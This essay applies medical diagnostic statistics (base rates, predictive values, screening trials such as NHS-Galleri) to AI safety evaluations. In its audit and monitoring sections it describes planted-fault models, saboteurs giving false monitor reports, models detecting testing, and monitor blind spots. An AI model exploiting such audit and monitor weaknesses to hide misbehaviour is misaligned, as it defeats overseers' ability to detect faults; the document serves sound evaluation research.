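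An invented example shows how it would work. Testers hold 50 conversations with a model, and an automated grader recognises 60% of faulty answers but also wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The testers report a fault if the grader flags at least three conversations. If the fault appears in a share *r* of conversations, the chance that the grader flags any one of them is:

0.60 × *r* + 0.01 × (1 − *r*)

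The binomial distribution then gives the chance of three or more flags:

| Share of conversations with the fault | Chance that the testers report it |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 20% | 96% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% |

The evaluation reliably detects faults that appear in about 20% of conversations or more. This threshold corresponds to an assay's limit of detection. If the testers had planted the fault only at a 50% rate, they would have reported nearly perfect sensitivity.

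The curve should include models without the fault, as in the first row, because testers could otherwise improve every other row by flagging more models. If they reported a fault after a single flag, they would wrongly report one in about 40% of fault-free models. Holding more conversations is a better way to catch weak faults. With 500 conversations and a threshold of ten flags, testers would have a more than 95% chance of detecting a fault that appears in 4% of conversations, and would wrongly report a fault in about 3% of fault-free models.

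A curve also lets evaluators estimate an overall detection rate for an explicit case mix. They multiply the detection rate at each strength by the share of faults they expect at that strength, then add the results. They don't yet know how strong naturally occurring faults tend to be, but they can repeat the calculation under several assumptions and see whether their decision changes.

Frequency is only one kind of strength, since some faults appear consistently but only in special circumstances. One AuditBench behaviour was to give purely positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely revealed this. A tool that had the model write messages as though it were the user did reveal it, because many of the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two models with weaker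 denial training. Evaluators would therefore need separate curves for how often a fault appears, how blatant it is and how specific its trigger is. Each point on a curve requires at least one newly trained model, which would be expensive for the largest models.

### Harmless behaviour that looks like the fault

Specificity also depends on the case mix, because some healthy people resemble the sick more than others. Smokers without cancer can have raised CEA, for example. *Diagnostic value of combined serum CEA and CA19-9 in colorectal cancer* warns that some studies of the CEA test used healthy people as controls while others used patients with benign bowel disease, which may have biased the comparison. Doctors often need help distinguishing cancer from other bowel diseases, but they rarely need a blood test to distinguish a cancer patient from someone in perfect health.

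Specificity depends on the mix of models in the same way as sensitivity. Suppose an audit wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless models and 40% of those with strange habits. If one in ten of the harmless models in the validation study is strange, the audit's specificity is about 95%. If half are strange, it is just under 80%.

Taylor and colleagues deliberately gave some harmless models in their test distracting habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. In the main exercise, the investigators at first wrongly flagged every harmless model, and they also missed one that really was underperforming. They had done better in an earlier trial with simpler models.

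Treutlein and colleagues accidentally made their test harder by using two fault-free models that misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. One of them gave a false and misleading report when asked to act as a monitor. The automated scores could not separate these models from the two subtler saboteurs. If they had compared the saboteurs with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs, and the automated auditor would have looked much better than it was.

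Sometimes the model assumed to be free of a fault has it too. Anthropic checked Bloom, its tool for generating evaluations automatically, by comparing ordinary Claude models with versions instructed to behave oddly in ten different ways. Bloom separated the two in nine cases. The tenth behaviour was self-promotion, and staff reviewing the transcripts found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often, so Bloom's result was correct.

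In *Artificial intelligence–based image analysis in clinical testing*, Egemen and Schiffman admit that early claims of outstanding accuracy for cervical screening software, including their own claims, were not confirmed by other researchers' results. Many images of the cervix fall between healthy and diseased, so they now label these "indeterminate" instead of forcing them into either category. They also found it very informative to check whether the software gives the same answer twice for these images. AI evaluators could likewise rerun an audit on models that scored near the threshold and report "indeterminate" when the verdict changes.

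## What does a positive or negative result mean when the danger is rare?

Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on cases whose true state researchers already know. A doctor with a positive result needs to know how likely the patient is to have the disease. That chance is the *positive predictive value*, and the chance that a negative result is right is the *negative predictive value*. Both depend on the *base rate*, the share of the people or systems tested that have the target condition.

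Suppose 10,000 people take a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of them have the disease (invented figures, used throughout this section). Of the 100 people with the disease, 90 test positive. Of the 9,900 without it, 495 also test positive. So only 90 of the 585 positive results are right, or 15.4%. Of the 9,415 people who test negative, ten have the disease, or 0.1%. Bayes' theorem expresses the same counting as two formulas, with *p* for the base rate:

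chance of disease after a positive = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

chance of disease after a negative = *p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

At a base rate of 30%, a positive result from the same test is right 88.5% of the time, and a negative result leaves a 4.3% chance of disease. (This assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which it may not if the case mix changes too.)

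Doctors see the effect when they use an exercise test to look for blocked heart arteries. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, the test flags about 70% of people who have the disease and 15% of those who don't. About 90% of men with typical angina, chest pain brought on by exertion, have the disease. A positive result raises that to 98% and a negative result lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would treat the patient either way, so many would skip the test.

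### Combining two tests

The calculation is simpler with odds. A result multiplies the odds of disease by its likelihood ratio, the share of diseased people who get that result divided by the share of healthy people who get it. For the invented test, the ratio is 90% / 5%, or 18, for a positive result and 10% / 95%, or about 0.105, for a negative one. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of disease start at 1:99. One positive result raises them to 18:99, which is the same 15.4%. A second positive, from another equally accurate test, raises them to 324:99, or about 77%.

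The second multiplication is valid only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If they give the same result for everybody, the chance stays at 15.4% after the second positive. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false alarms, the chance rises only to about 25%.

Two AI evaluations can easily share a flaw. If the same automated grader marks both and accepts wrong answers that sound confident, a weak model can pass both. If testers use the same poor prompts in both, a capable model can fail both. At a base rate of 30%, two independent negative results would leave a 0.5% chance that the model has the capability. If the two evaluations miss the same models, the chance stays at 4.3%, the same as after one negative result.

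Medical researchers would check whether two tests share flaws by giving many patients both tests and a definitive procedure. They would then measure the second test's accuracy separately among people who tested positive and negative on the first. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* says that researchers seldom do this. AI evaluators could try it with planted-case models, but they would need many such models. Kaur describes a shared flaw that more evaluations wouldn't fix. If a model detects that it is being tested and follows one strategy throughout, all the evaluations together can reveal no more than that strategy does.

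Kaur also uses likelihood ratios to criticise the attack success rate, the figure that red-teamers usually report. Suppose a red-teaming procedure draws harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If another procedure has the same 90% success rate against dangerous models but also succeeds against 85% of acceptable ones, even five separate failures reduce the odds by a factor of less than eight. Testers can measure the success rate against dangerous models on a model known to have the capability, and Kaur observes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate.

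### How likely must the danger be before anyone acts?

Whether a 15.4% chance of disease is a good reason to treat someone depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a person who has the disease and *C* the harm of treating a person who doesn't. Treatment does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which rearranges to:

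*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

A sick patient who goes untreated loses the benefit *B*, so *B* is the harm from a miss and *C* is the harm from a false alarm. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* credits the formula to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. It gives the example of patients who may have a blood clot in the lungs but are allergic to the dye for the definitive scan. Many doctors would give these patients blood thinners even if the chance of a clot were only 5% to 10%.

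If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a 1/51 chance of danger, or about 2%. Suppose a safety team uses this threshold to decide whether to add safeguards to a model, and its evaluation is as accurate as the invented medical test. At a base rate of 1%, the result determines the decision, because the chance of danger is 15.4% after a positive and 0.1% after a negative. At a base rate of 30%, the chance is still 4.3% after a negative, so the team should add the safeguards whatever the result. The evaluation could change that decision only if the team raised its sensitivity to about 96% or added a second, independent evaluation.

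Pauker and Kassirer added two more thresholds for the probability of disease in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Doctors should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and they should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, these thresholds are about 0.1% and 16% for the invented test. Any harm or cost from the test would narrow the range between them.

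Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues acknowledge in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that doctors have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice. They also warn against counting the same risk twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, and then include the chance of that event in the benefit of treatment.

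A safety team could make a similar mistake. If *p* is the chance that a model has a dangerous capability, the team should lower its estimate of the harm from a miss to reflect the chance that nobody misuses the capability. If *p* is already the chance of a catastrophe, doing so would discount the harm twice and set the threshold too high.

### Judging whether a model has a capability

For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the base rate is the probability, before testing, that the new model has the capability. A doctor can estimate the equivalent figure from similar patients, but evaluators have almost no confirmed cases to count. Kaur calls the base rates for chemical, biological and similar harms "contested and largely unmeasured". They presumably rise with each generation as models become more capable. The table shows what this does to the same evaluation, with a threshold of 2%:

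| Chance of capability before testing | After a positive | After a negative | Can the result change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 5% | 48.6% | 0.6% | Yes |
| 10% | 66.7% | 1.2% | Yes |
| 20% | 81.8% | 2.6% | No |
| 30% | 88.5% | 4.3% | No |
| 50% | 94.7% | 9.5% | No |

A negative result that justified releasing one model without extra safeguards may therefore not justify releasing its successor. Some developers deal with this by adding safeguards once they "cannot rule out" a capability. A negative result may also leave experts disagreeing about whether to add safeguards. If one expert initially puts the probability of danger at 5% and another at 30%, a negative result lowers their estimates to 0.6% and 4.3%. After a second, independent negative result, both estimates would be below 2%.

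Developers also need to know how late they are likely to notice that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this. They put all dangers on one scale and assume that AI systems move up it over time. Evaluators have tests for different levels. A test for a level that the system hasn't reached never gives a positive result, and tests for lower levels detect the danger at some rate *r*, which can vary along the scale. The evaluators' estimate of the danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the system's true level is *y*, the probability that this estimate is no higher than some level *x* is:

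exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *x* to *y*

For example, if the rate is 0.5 per unit of danger and the system is five units past the threshold, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is exp(−2.5), or 8%.

Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests on a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5 and systems that advance one unit per time step. The stronger set has four times the detection rate of the weaker one and detects that a system has crossed the threshold after 0.5 steps on average. The weaker set takes 1.5 steps on average and misses the crossing altogether slightly less than 10% of the time. When both detection rates fall to 0.1 beyond level 6, as might happen if evaluators couldn't afford to develop harder tests, the stronger set misses the crossing about 10% of the time and the weaker set 40%. If the threshold is above the level where detection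 rates fall, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Testing only for the most severe dangers doesn't work well either. Evaluators greatly underestimate the danger of earlier systems, and in the example they detect the threshold crossing about one step later. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulate developers who invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back under competitive pressure. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the estimates fall far behind just as systems pass the threshold.

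These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR, but found it too difficult to estimate the detection rates of real tests. They also assume that tests never give false positives, so in their model a positive result is always right, whatever the base rate. The formula also treats the tests as independent, so if they share a flaw, evaluators will miss crossings more often than it predicts.

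### Searching many outputs for a rare fault

Developers also use automated monitors to check large numbers of outputs or agent runs for misbehaviour. The base rate is the share of runs that contain misbehaviour, which may be tiny. Suppose one run in 10,000 contains misbehaviour, and a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In a million runs, it will flag 90 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be real. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 11,000.

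The monitor may still be worth using, because a false alarm may take only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If missing a bad run is 200 times as bad as reading a harmless one, it is worth reading any run with more than about a 0.5% chance of being bad, though somebody has to read 10,000 runs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, reports the share of bad cases that a monitor misses and the share of harmless cases that it flags, and warns that too many false alarms can overwhelm reviewers. Developers need the base rate as well as these two figures to work out how many alarms will be real.

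*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI models can predict misbehaviour before it happens, and calculates the share of alarms that would be right if 8% of cases were harmful. The 8% is an estimate of how often users make malicious requests, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses no more than 25% of harmful cases and at least 70% of its alarms are right. A monitor that barely met both conditions would wrongly flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. If only one case in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 3% of that monitor's alarms would be right.

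### When testers see no failures at all

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and never see it misbehave. If the true rate of misbehaviour is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Statisticians call the general version the *rule of three*: after *n* trials without an event, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

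Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, as long as there are more than 30 patients. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, applies it to drug trials, where a side effect absent in a group of 100 patients may still affect up to 3% of patients. Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, for the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. AI models may have far more users than most drugs, and at a million uses a day, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures daily.

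The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but benchmark designers often write many prompts from one template. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as only about 274 independent ones, which roughly doubles the upper limit to 1.1%. Similarly, an expert who asks a model 100 questions, each building on the last answer, has run only one trial.

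Users receive individual responses after release, so testers also have to measure how often a response is harmful. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 harmful prompts. According to Kaur, this supports a rate of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the published figures don't include how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Even a per-response rate would apply only to prompts like those in the test.

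Kaur calculates the required sample size from the decision threshold. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. To justify release, a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, must reduce those odds by a factor of 100. If an unsafe model would give harmful answers to 1% of prompts and an acceptable one to half as many, this takes 915 independent prompts. If the unsafe model's rate is 0.1%, it takes 9,204, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unsafe model's rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur argues that developers should then stop building larger benchmarks for that danger and rely on other evidence.

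### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from each prompt by estimating how often it produces a harmful answer than by recording whether one answer was harmful. A model's answers vary, so a prompt it usually refuses may still produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the prompt's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a particular answer, by computing its probability directly from the model. Small probabilities add up across prompts, so if 10,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

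Most of the risk usually comes from the few worst prompts, and a larger deployment will include worse ones than the test did. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, estimate how much worse with *extreme value theory*, which engineers use to predict rare floods. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and assume that the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the size of the deployment.

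For example, suppose that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1.1%. The scores are about −2.0 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.5 to the score. Extending the line gives a probability of about 7% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 19% for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and they used small samples to predict the worst prompt in much larger ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried, and 86% of the time when they went from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

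Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses the same answer in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous of 10,000 prompts would succeed more than half the time. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, but a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in a real task.

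The method avoids part of Kaur's limit because it uses information from prompts that have not yet produced any harm, but testers have to assume that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues tested the method on models from 2024 and on samples at most 1,000 times as large as the original. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail.

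*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has a similar aim. It estimates each prompt's chance of producing harm, then calculates how likely a larger set is to include a prompt above a chosen danger level. If 99.9% of test prompts are below that level, 3,000 new prompts of the same kind have a 95% chance of including at least one above it. The experiment took 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions and used 30% of these 7,725 prompts to forecast the risk in the rest. Real users would ask a much wider range of questions.

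## Why have accurate screening tests failed to help patients?

Doctors can use an accurate test and interpret its results correctly without improving their patients' health. The best-documented examples come from cancer screening, in which doctors test people without symptoms, hoping to find cancers early enough to cure. Some kinds of screening, such as testing for bowel cancer, save lives, but others have found more cancers, or found them earlier, without preventing deaths. Researchers learned this by following hundreds of thousands of people for years and counting deaths.

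### How survival figures mislead

Patients whose cancer was found by screening nearly always live longer after diagnosis than other patients, even when screening is useless, so this obvious comparison does not show that screening works.

Suppose that a group of people develop a cancer that causes symptoms at 67 and kills them at 70, whatever doctors do (the figures in this part are invented). Without screening, doctors diagnose them at 67, and none of them survive for five years after diagnosis. With screening, doctors find the cancer at 63, and all of them survive for five years after diagnosis. They still die at 70, but they know about their cancer for four more years. Those four years are the *lead time*, and the false improvement in survival is *lead-time bias*.

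Screening also tends to find the less dangerous cancers, because a slow-growing tumour spends longer in the body before it causes symptoms. Suppose that 100 fast-growing and 100 slow-growing cancers become detectable in a region each year, and that the fast ones cause symptoms after one year and the slow ones after four. On any given day, about 100 fast and 400 slow cancers are detectable but have not yet caused symptoms, so 80% of the cancers found in one round of screening will be slow. If 20% of patients with fast cancers and 80% of those with slow ones survive for ten years, however doctors find the disease, then 68% of the patients found by screening will survive, compared with 50% of patients in a region without screening. Screening has again helped nobody, and the difference in survival is due to *length bias*.

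At the extreme, screening finds a tumour that grows so slowly it would never have caused symptoms in the person's lifetime, or that would have disappeared by itself. This is called *overdiagnosis*. Treatment can only harm the patient, who still counts as a survivor in the statistics. Researchers avoid all three errors by offering screening to one population but not to a similar one, then comparing deaths from the cancer among everyone in each, including people who tested negative.

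### Neuroblastoma: tumours that would have gone away

Neuroblastoma is a cancer of nerve tissue that mostly affects young children. Screening babies for it seemed sensible because most of these tumours release substances detectable in urine, and older children with advanced disease often die. Japan introduced national screening in the 1980s, and nearly all the babies whose tumours it found survived.

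Two studies published in 2002 tested whether screening was responsible. In Quebec, Woods and colleagues offered the urine test at three weeks and six months of age to all of the roughly 477,000 children born over five years. The death rate from neuroblastoma was no lower than in unscreened populations elsewhere in North America. In Germany, Schilling and colleagues screened almost 1.5 million children at about one year of age and compared them with children in states without screening. Three of the 149 children whose tumours the test found died, compared with 14 of the 55 whose tumours it missed.

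Screening did not appear to reduce deaths from neuroblastoma, although a doctor who saw only these figures might conclude that it had saved many lives. About 1.3 in 100,000 screened children died of the disease, compared with 1.2 in 100,000 in the other states, and the rates of stage 4 disease were also nearly identical. Schilling and colleagues estimated that screening had overdiagnosed about seven children in 100,000, or roughly 100 of the 149. Neither study assigned children at random, but they would very likely have detected an effect as large as the survival figures implied.

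### Ovarian cancer: earlier detection without fewer deaths

Doctors usually find ovarian cancer late, when they can cure few patients. A British trial randomly assigned about 202,000 women aged 50 to 74 to an annual blood test for a protein called CA-125, an annual ultrasound scan, or no screening, which was the largest group. Women in the blood-test group also had an ultrasound if their CA-125 level rose suspiciously. In its first round, the blood-test programme detected about 89% of cancers, with a specificity of 99.8%.

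Menon and colleagues reported the deaths in 2021, after following the women for a median of 16 years. The blood-test group had 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers than the unscreened group. About 1% of women in each group were diagnosed, so there was no large excess of cancers like the one among the German children. Yet about 0.6% of each group died of the disease (296 of 50,625 women in the blood-test group and 619 of 101,314 unscreened women), and ultrasound screening did no better.

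Screening shifted diagnoses to earlier stages but made no detectable difference to how many women died. One plausible explanation is that the cancers diagnosed earlier were already too aggressive for the treatments available. A shift towards earlier stages is therefore not proof that screening benefits patients.

### Prostate cancer: a small benefit and much harm

PSA screening does prevent some deaths. The European trial of PSA testing randomly assigned about 162,000 men aged 55 to 69 to be invited for screening or not, and Roobol and colleagues published its 23-year results in 2025. The invited men were 13% less likely to die of prostate cancer, which amounts to one death prevented for every 456 men invited.

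It also produced about 27 extra diagnoses per 1,000 men, or 12 for every death prevented. Many of the extra cancers would never have troubled the men who had them, and surgery or radiotherapy for prostate cancer can cause incontinence and impotence. After 16 years there had been 18 extra diagnoses per death prevented. The ratio has since improved because prostate cancer is slow to kill, so a trial that stopped early would have made screening look worse than it is.

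Whether PSA screening is worthwhile depends partly on how a man weighs a small chance of avoiding death from cancer against a larger chance of living with side effects. It also depends on what doctors do after the test. They now monitor many low-risk cancers instead of operating, and often scan the prostate before taking a biopsy. Both changes reduce the harm of screening even if the blood test is no more accurate than before.

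### NHS-Galleri: the newest case

The Galleri test looks for chemical tags on DNA that tumours shed into the blood and predicts where in the body the tumour is. Its maker, the American company GRAIL, funded a randomised trial in England's National Health Service (NHS) and shared responsibility for the design and analysis with an academic trials unit. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, September 2026) reported the main results.

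The trial enrolled 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and took their blood at up to three annual visits. Laboratory staff tested the samples from half of them and stored the rest. Participants didn't know which group they were in unless they tested positive, in which case nurses referred them for urgent investigation. More than 88% came back for the third sample. Everyone could continue with the usual NHS screening.

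The test performed roughly as GRAIL had claimed. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test in the randomized controlled NHS-Galleri*, report a specificity of 99.55%. Of 1,801 positive results, 937 (52%) were correct, which is a high proportion for screening, where the disease is rare. Sensitivity was only 30.7% for all cancers diagnosed within a year of the blood sample.

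The share of positive results that were correct fell from 58% in the first round to 46% in the third. The base rate explains little of this drop, because the share of participants diagnosed with cancer within a year of each sample stayed at about 1.5% to 1.6%. Sensitivity, however, fell from 37% to 27%, presumably because the first round had already removed the cancers that were easiest to detect. Results from the first round alone would therefore have overstated the test's accuracy in repeated screening.

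The trial mainly examined whether testing would reduce the number of people diagnosed at stage III or IV with any of 12 cancers that cause most cancer deaths. Computer simulations had suggested a fall of about 20%. Instead, there were 706 such diagnoses in the tested group and 688 in the control group. The table gives the rate in the tested group divided by the rate in the control group, with 95% intervals, so a figure below 1 means the tested group had a lower rate.

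| Round | Stages III and IV together | Stage IV alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.19 (0.98 to 1.43) | 0.91 (0.71 to 1.18) |
| Second | 0.95 (0.77 to 1.17) | 0.78 (0.57 to 1.06) |
| Third | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.07) | 0.74 (0.57 to 0.95) |
| **All three** | **1.03 (0.92 to 1.14)** | **0.86 (0.74 to 1.00)** |

The tested group had 53 fewer stage IV diagnoses than the control group (341 against 394) but 73 more stage III diagnoses (360 against 287). GRAIL's announcement of its third-quarter results (GRAIL, 2026) describes a fall of more than 20% in stage IV diagnoses. That figure matches the second and third rounds, but the fall over the whole trial was 14%.

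#### The investigators' reading

Sasieni and colleagues think that the trial may have been too short. The first time people have the test, it finds cancers that have been growing unnoticed for years. Some would otherwise have been found at stage IV, and finding them at stage III is an improvement that the main measure doesn't capture. Others would have been found at stage III anyway, but only after the trial's follow-up ended, so for now they count against the test. Lead time therefore makes the test look worse here, the opposite of its effect in the survival example. If this explanation is right, the excess of stage III cancers should shrink as the control group's cancers are found.

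The later rounds fit this account, since both ratios fell each year. The tested group also had 21% fewer cancers diagnosed after emergency hospital visits, and cancers found that way tend to have worse outcomes. Charles Swanton, the trial's co-chief investigator, calls the fall in stage IV cancers clinically meaningful on the NHS-Galleri website, because for many cancers patients do far better if doctors catch the disease before that stage. The researchers plan another analysis with 12 more months of data.

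Cristian Tomasetti, a cancer researcher who helped develop a competing test, called the missed goal "kind of a technicality", according to WVIA's *FDA advisory panel recommends a first*. He said longer studies were still needed to confirm the shift to earlier stages.

#### The critics' reading

The trial's statistical plan allowed formal tests of further outcomes only if the trial met its main one. Sasieni and colleagues therefore present the stage IV figures as descriptive, and the interval for all three rounds reaches 1.00, the value for no effect. An editorial published alongside the trial in the New England Journal of Medicine gave "an unambiguous 'no'" to the question of whether the test is ready for population screening, as quoted by Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III and*.

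Others doubt the trial's use of late-stage cancer as a surrogate endpoint for death. The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials* reports on a study of past screening for five types of cancer. One of the study's researchers said that the relationship between late-stage diagnoses and deaths is unknown for many of the other cancers these tests detect, so it is difficult to predict deaths from a total that combines all the cancers. GRAIL stands by its choice and points out that the study concerned tests for single cancers. Even so, the ovarian trial is an awkward precedent for GRAIL, because its fall in stage IV cancers was larger than Galleri's over the whole trial and didn't lead to fewer deaths.

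The tested group also had 237 more people diagnosed with cancer (3,637 against 3,400). Sasieni and colleagues can't yet tell how much of this excess is due to earlier diagnosis and how much to overdiagnosis. They think overdiagnosis is unlikely, because tumours that shed DNA into the blood tend to be aggressive and patients with positive results had about average survival in earlier studies. The planned follow-up should help separate the two, because an excess caused by earlier diagnosis eventually disappears, unlike one caused by overdiagnosis.

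Phil Castle, who directs cancer prevention at the US National Cancer Institute, worries that the test could give people a false sense of security, WVIA reports. Neal and colleagues' figures support his concern, since a negative result offered only slight reassurance. About 1.5% of people were diagnosed with cancer within a year of each test, and the chance was still 1.1% after a negative result.

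On present evidence, the critics are more convincing about what the trial established, but the investigators' hypothesis about later results is reasonable. Sasieni and colleagues plan to compare cancer deaths three and six years after the final visits. However, they did not design the trial to be large enough to settle whether deaths differ, so even those results may be unclear.

### The FDA panel's vote

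On 23 September 2026, the day after the trial's publication, ten outside advisers to the FDA voted on the test. They also considered a North American study of more than 35,000 people. According to Mogensen's *Blood test for multiple cancers clears crucial hurdle on track to FDA*, the votes were:

| Question | Yes | No | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test safe? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Is it effective? | 6 | 4 | 0 |
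| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 7 | 2 | 1 |

At least one adviser must have thought the benefits of Galleri outweighed the risks without accepting that GRAIL had shown the test to be effective. The panel also recommended that GRAIL avoid calling Galleri an "early" detection test, as WVIA reports, and tell people to keep having their usual screening.

The FDA doesn't have to follow the panel's advice. On 4 November, GRAIL said it expected a decision by early in the first quarter of 2027. Doctors in the United States can already prescribe the test without FDA approval, but Congress has agreed that the public Medicare programme will cover multi-cancer tests that the FDA approves.

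### Four conditions for a useful test

An accurate test helps patients only if it meets four conditions:

1. **The result is new information.** A positive Galleri result meets this condition, because it raises the chance of cancer from about 1.5% to 52%. A negative result barely does.
2. **The result changes what somebody does.** If a patient is too frail for any treatment, even a correct diagnosis may change nothing.
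3. **The action works.** It must work better because of the test than it would have worked later. Ovarian screening appears to have failed here.
4. **The gain is larger than the harm.** The harm includes false alarms, overdiagnosis, side effects of treatment and false reassurance, as well as any injury from the test itself.

The first three conditions multiply, so a weakness in any of them limits the whole benefit. Suppose that 10,000 people take the invented test used earlier, which finds 90 of 100 cancers and gives 495 false alarms. Doctors would have found 50 of the 90 just as early without the test, so it leads to earlier diagnosis for 40 people. Thirty of the 40 are treated, and treating them earlier saves one in ten, or three lives. The fourth condition is then a judgement about whether saving three lives justifies 495 false alarms and the side effects of treatment for the other 27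 patients.

On the same assumptions, a test with 100% sensitivity would save 3.3 lives instead of three. If earlier treatment worked twice as well, the original test would save six.

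## Do AI evaluations lead to better decisions?

An accurate AI evaluation, like an accurate cancer screening test, can fail to prevent any harm. This happens if the developer would have added the same safeguards without the score, or if the safeguards don't work. An evaluation has *decision utility* when it changes a decision and the new decision leads to less harm, or less needless restriction, than the one that would have been made without it.

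The four conditions for a useful medical test also apply to AI evaluations, with safeguards in place of treatment. The harms to weigh are needless restrictions and any damage from the testing.

Mondal and Bhardwaj use "utility" differently, to mean the change in what a person can do by using an AI system, which is a property of the product and not of its evaluations. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, come closer to the sense used here. They describe managers who must decide whether to adopt an AI system with little more than benchmark scores to go on, and compare this evidence to a clinical trial without the later monitoring that shows what a drug does in ordinary use. These managers are choosing tools for an organisation, which is a different decision from a developer's choice of whether to release a model.

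### Acting when testers can't rule out a danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy required these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined that Opus 4 crossed this threshold but could not rule it out. The policy allows Anthropic to apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

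The system card, the report on testing that accompanied the release, also covers a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged not to need ASL-3. These are some of the biology results that Anthropic lists:

| Evaluation | Anthropic's stated threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people (score relative to internet only) | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
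| Long virology task 1 | Rules out danger below 50%, rules it in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

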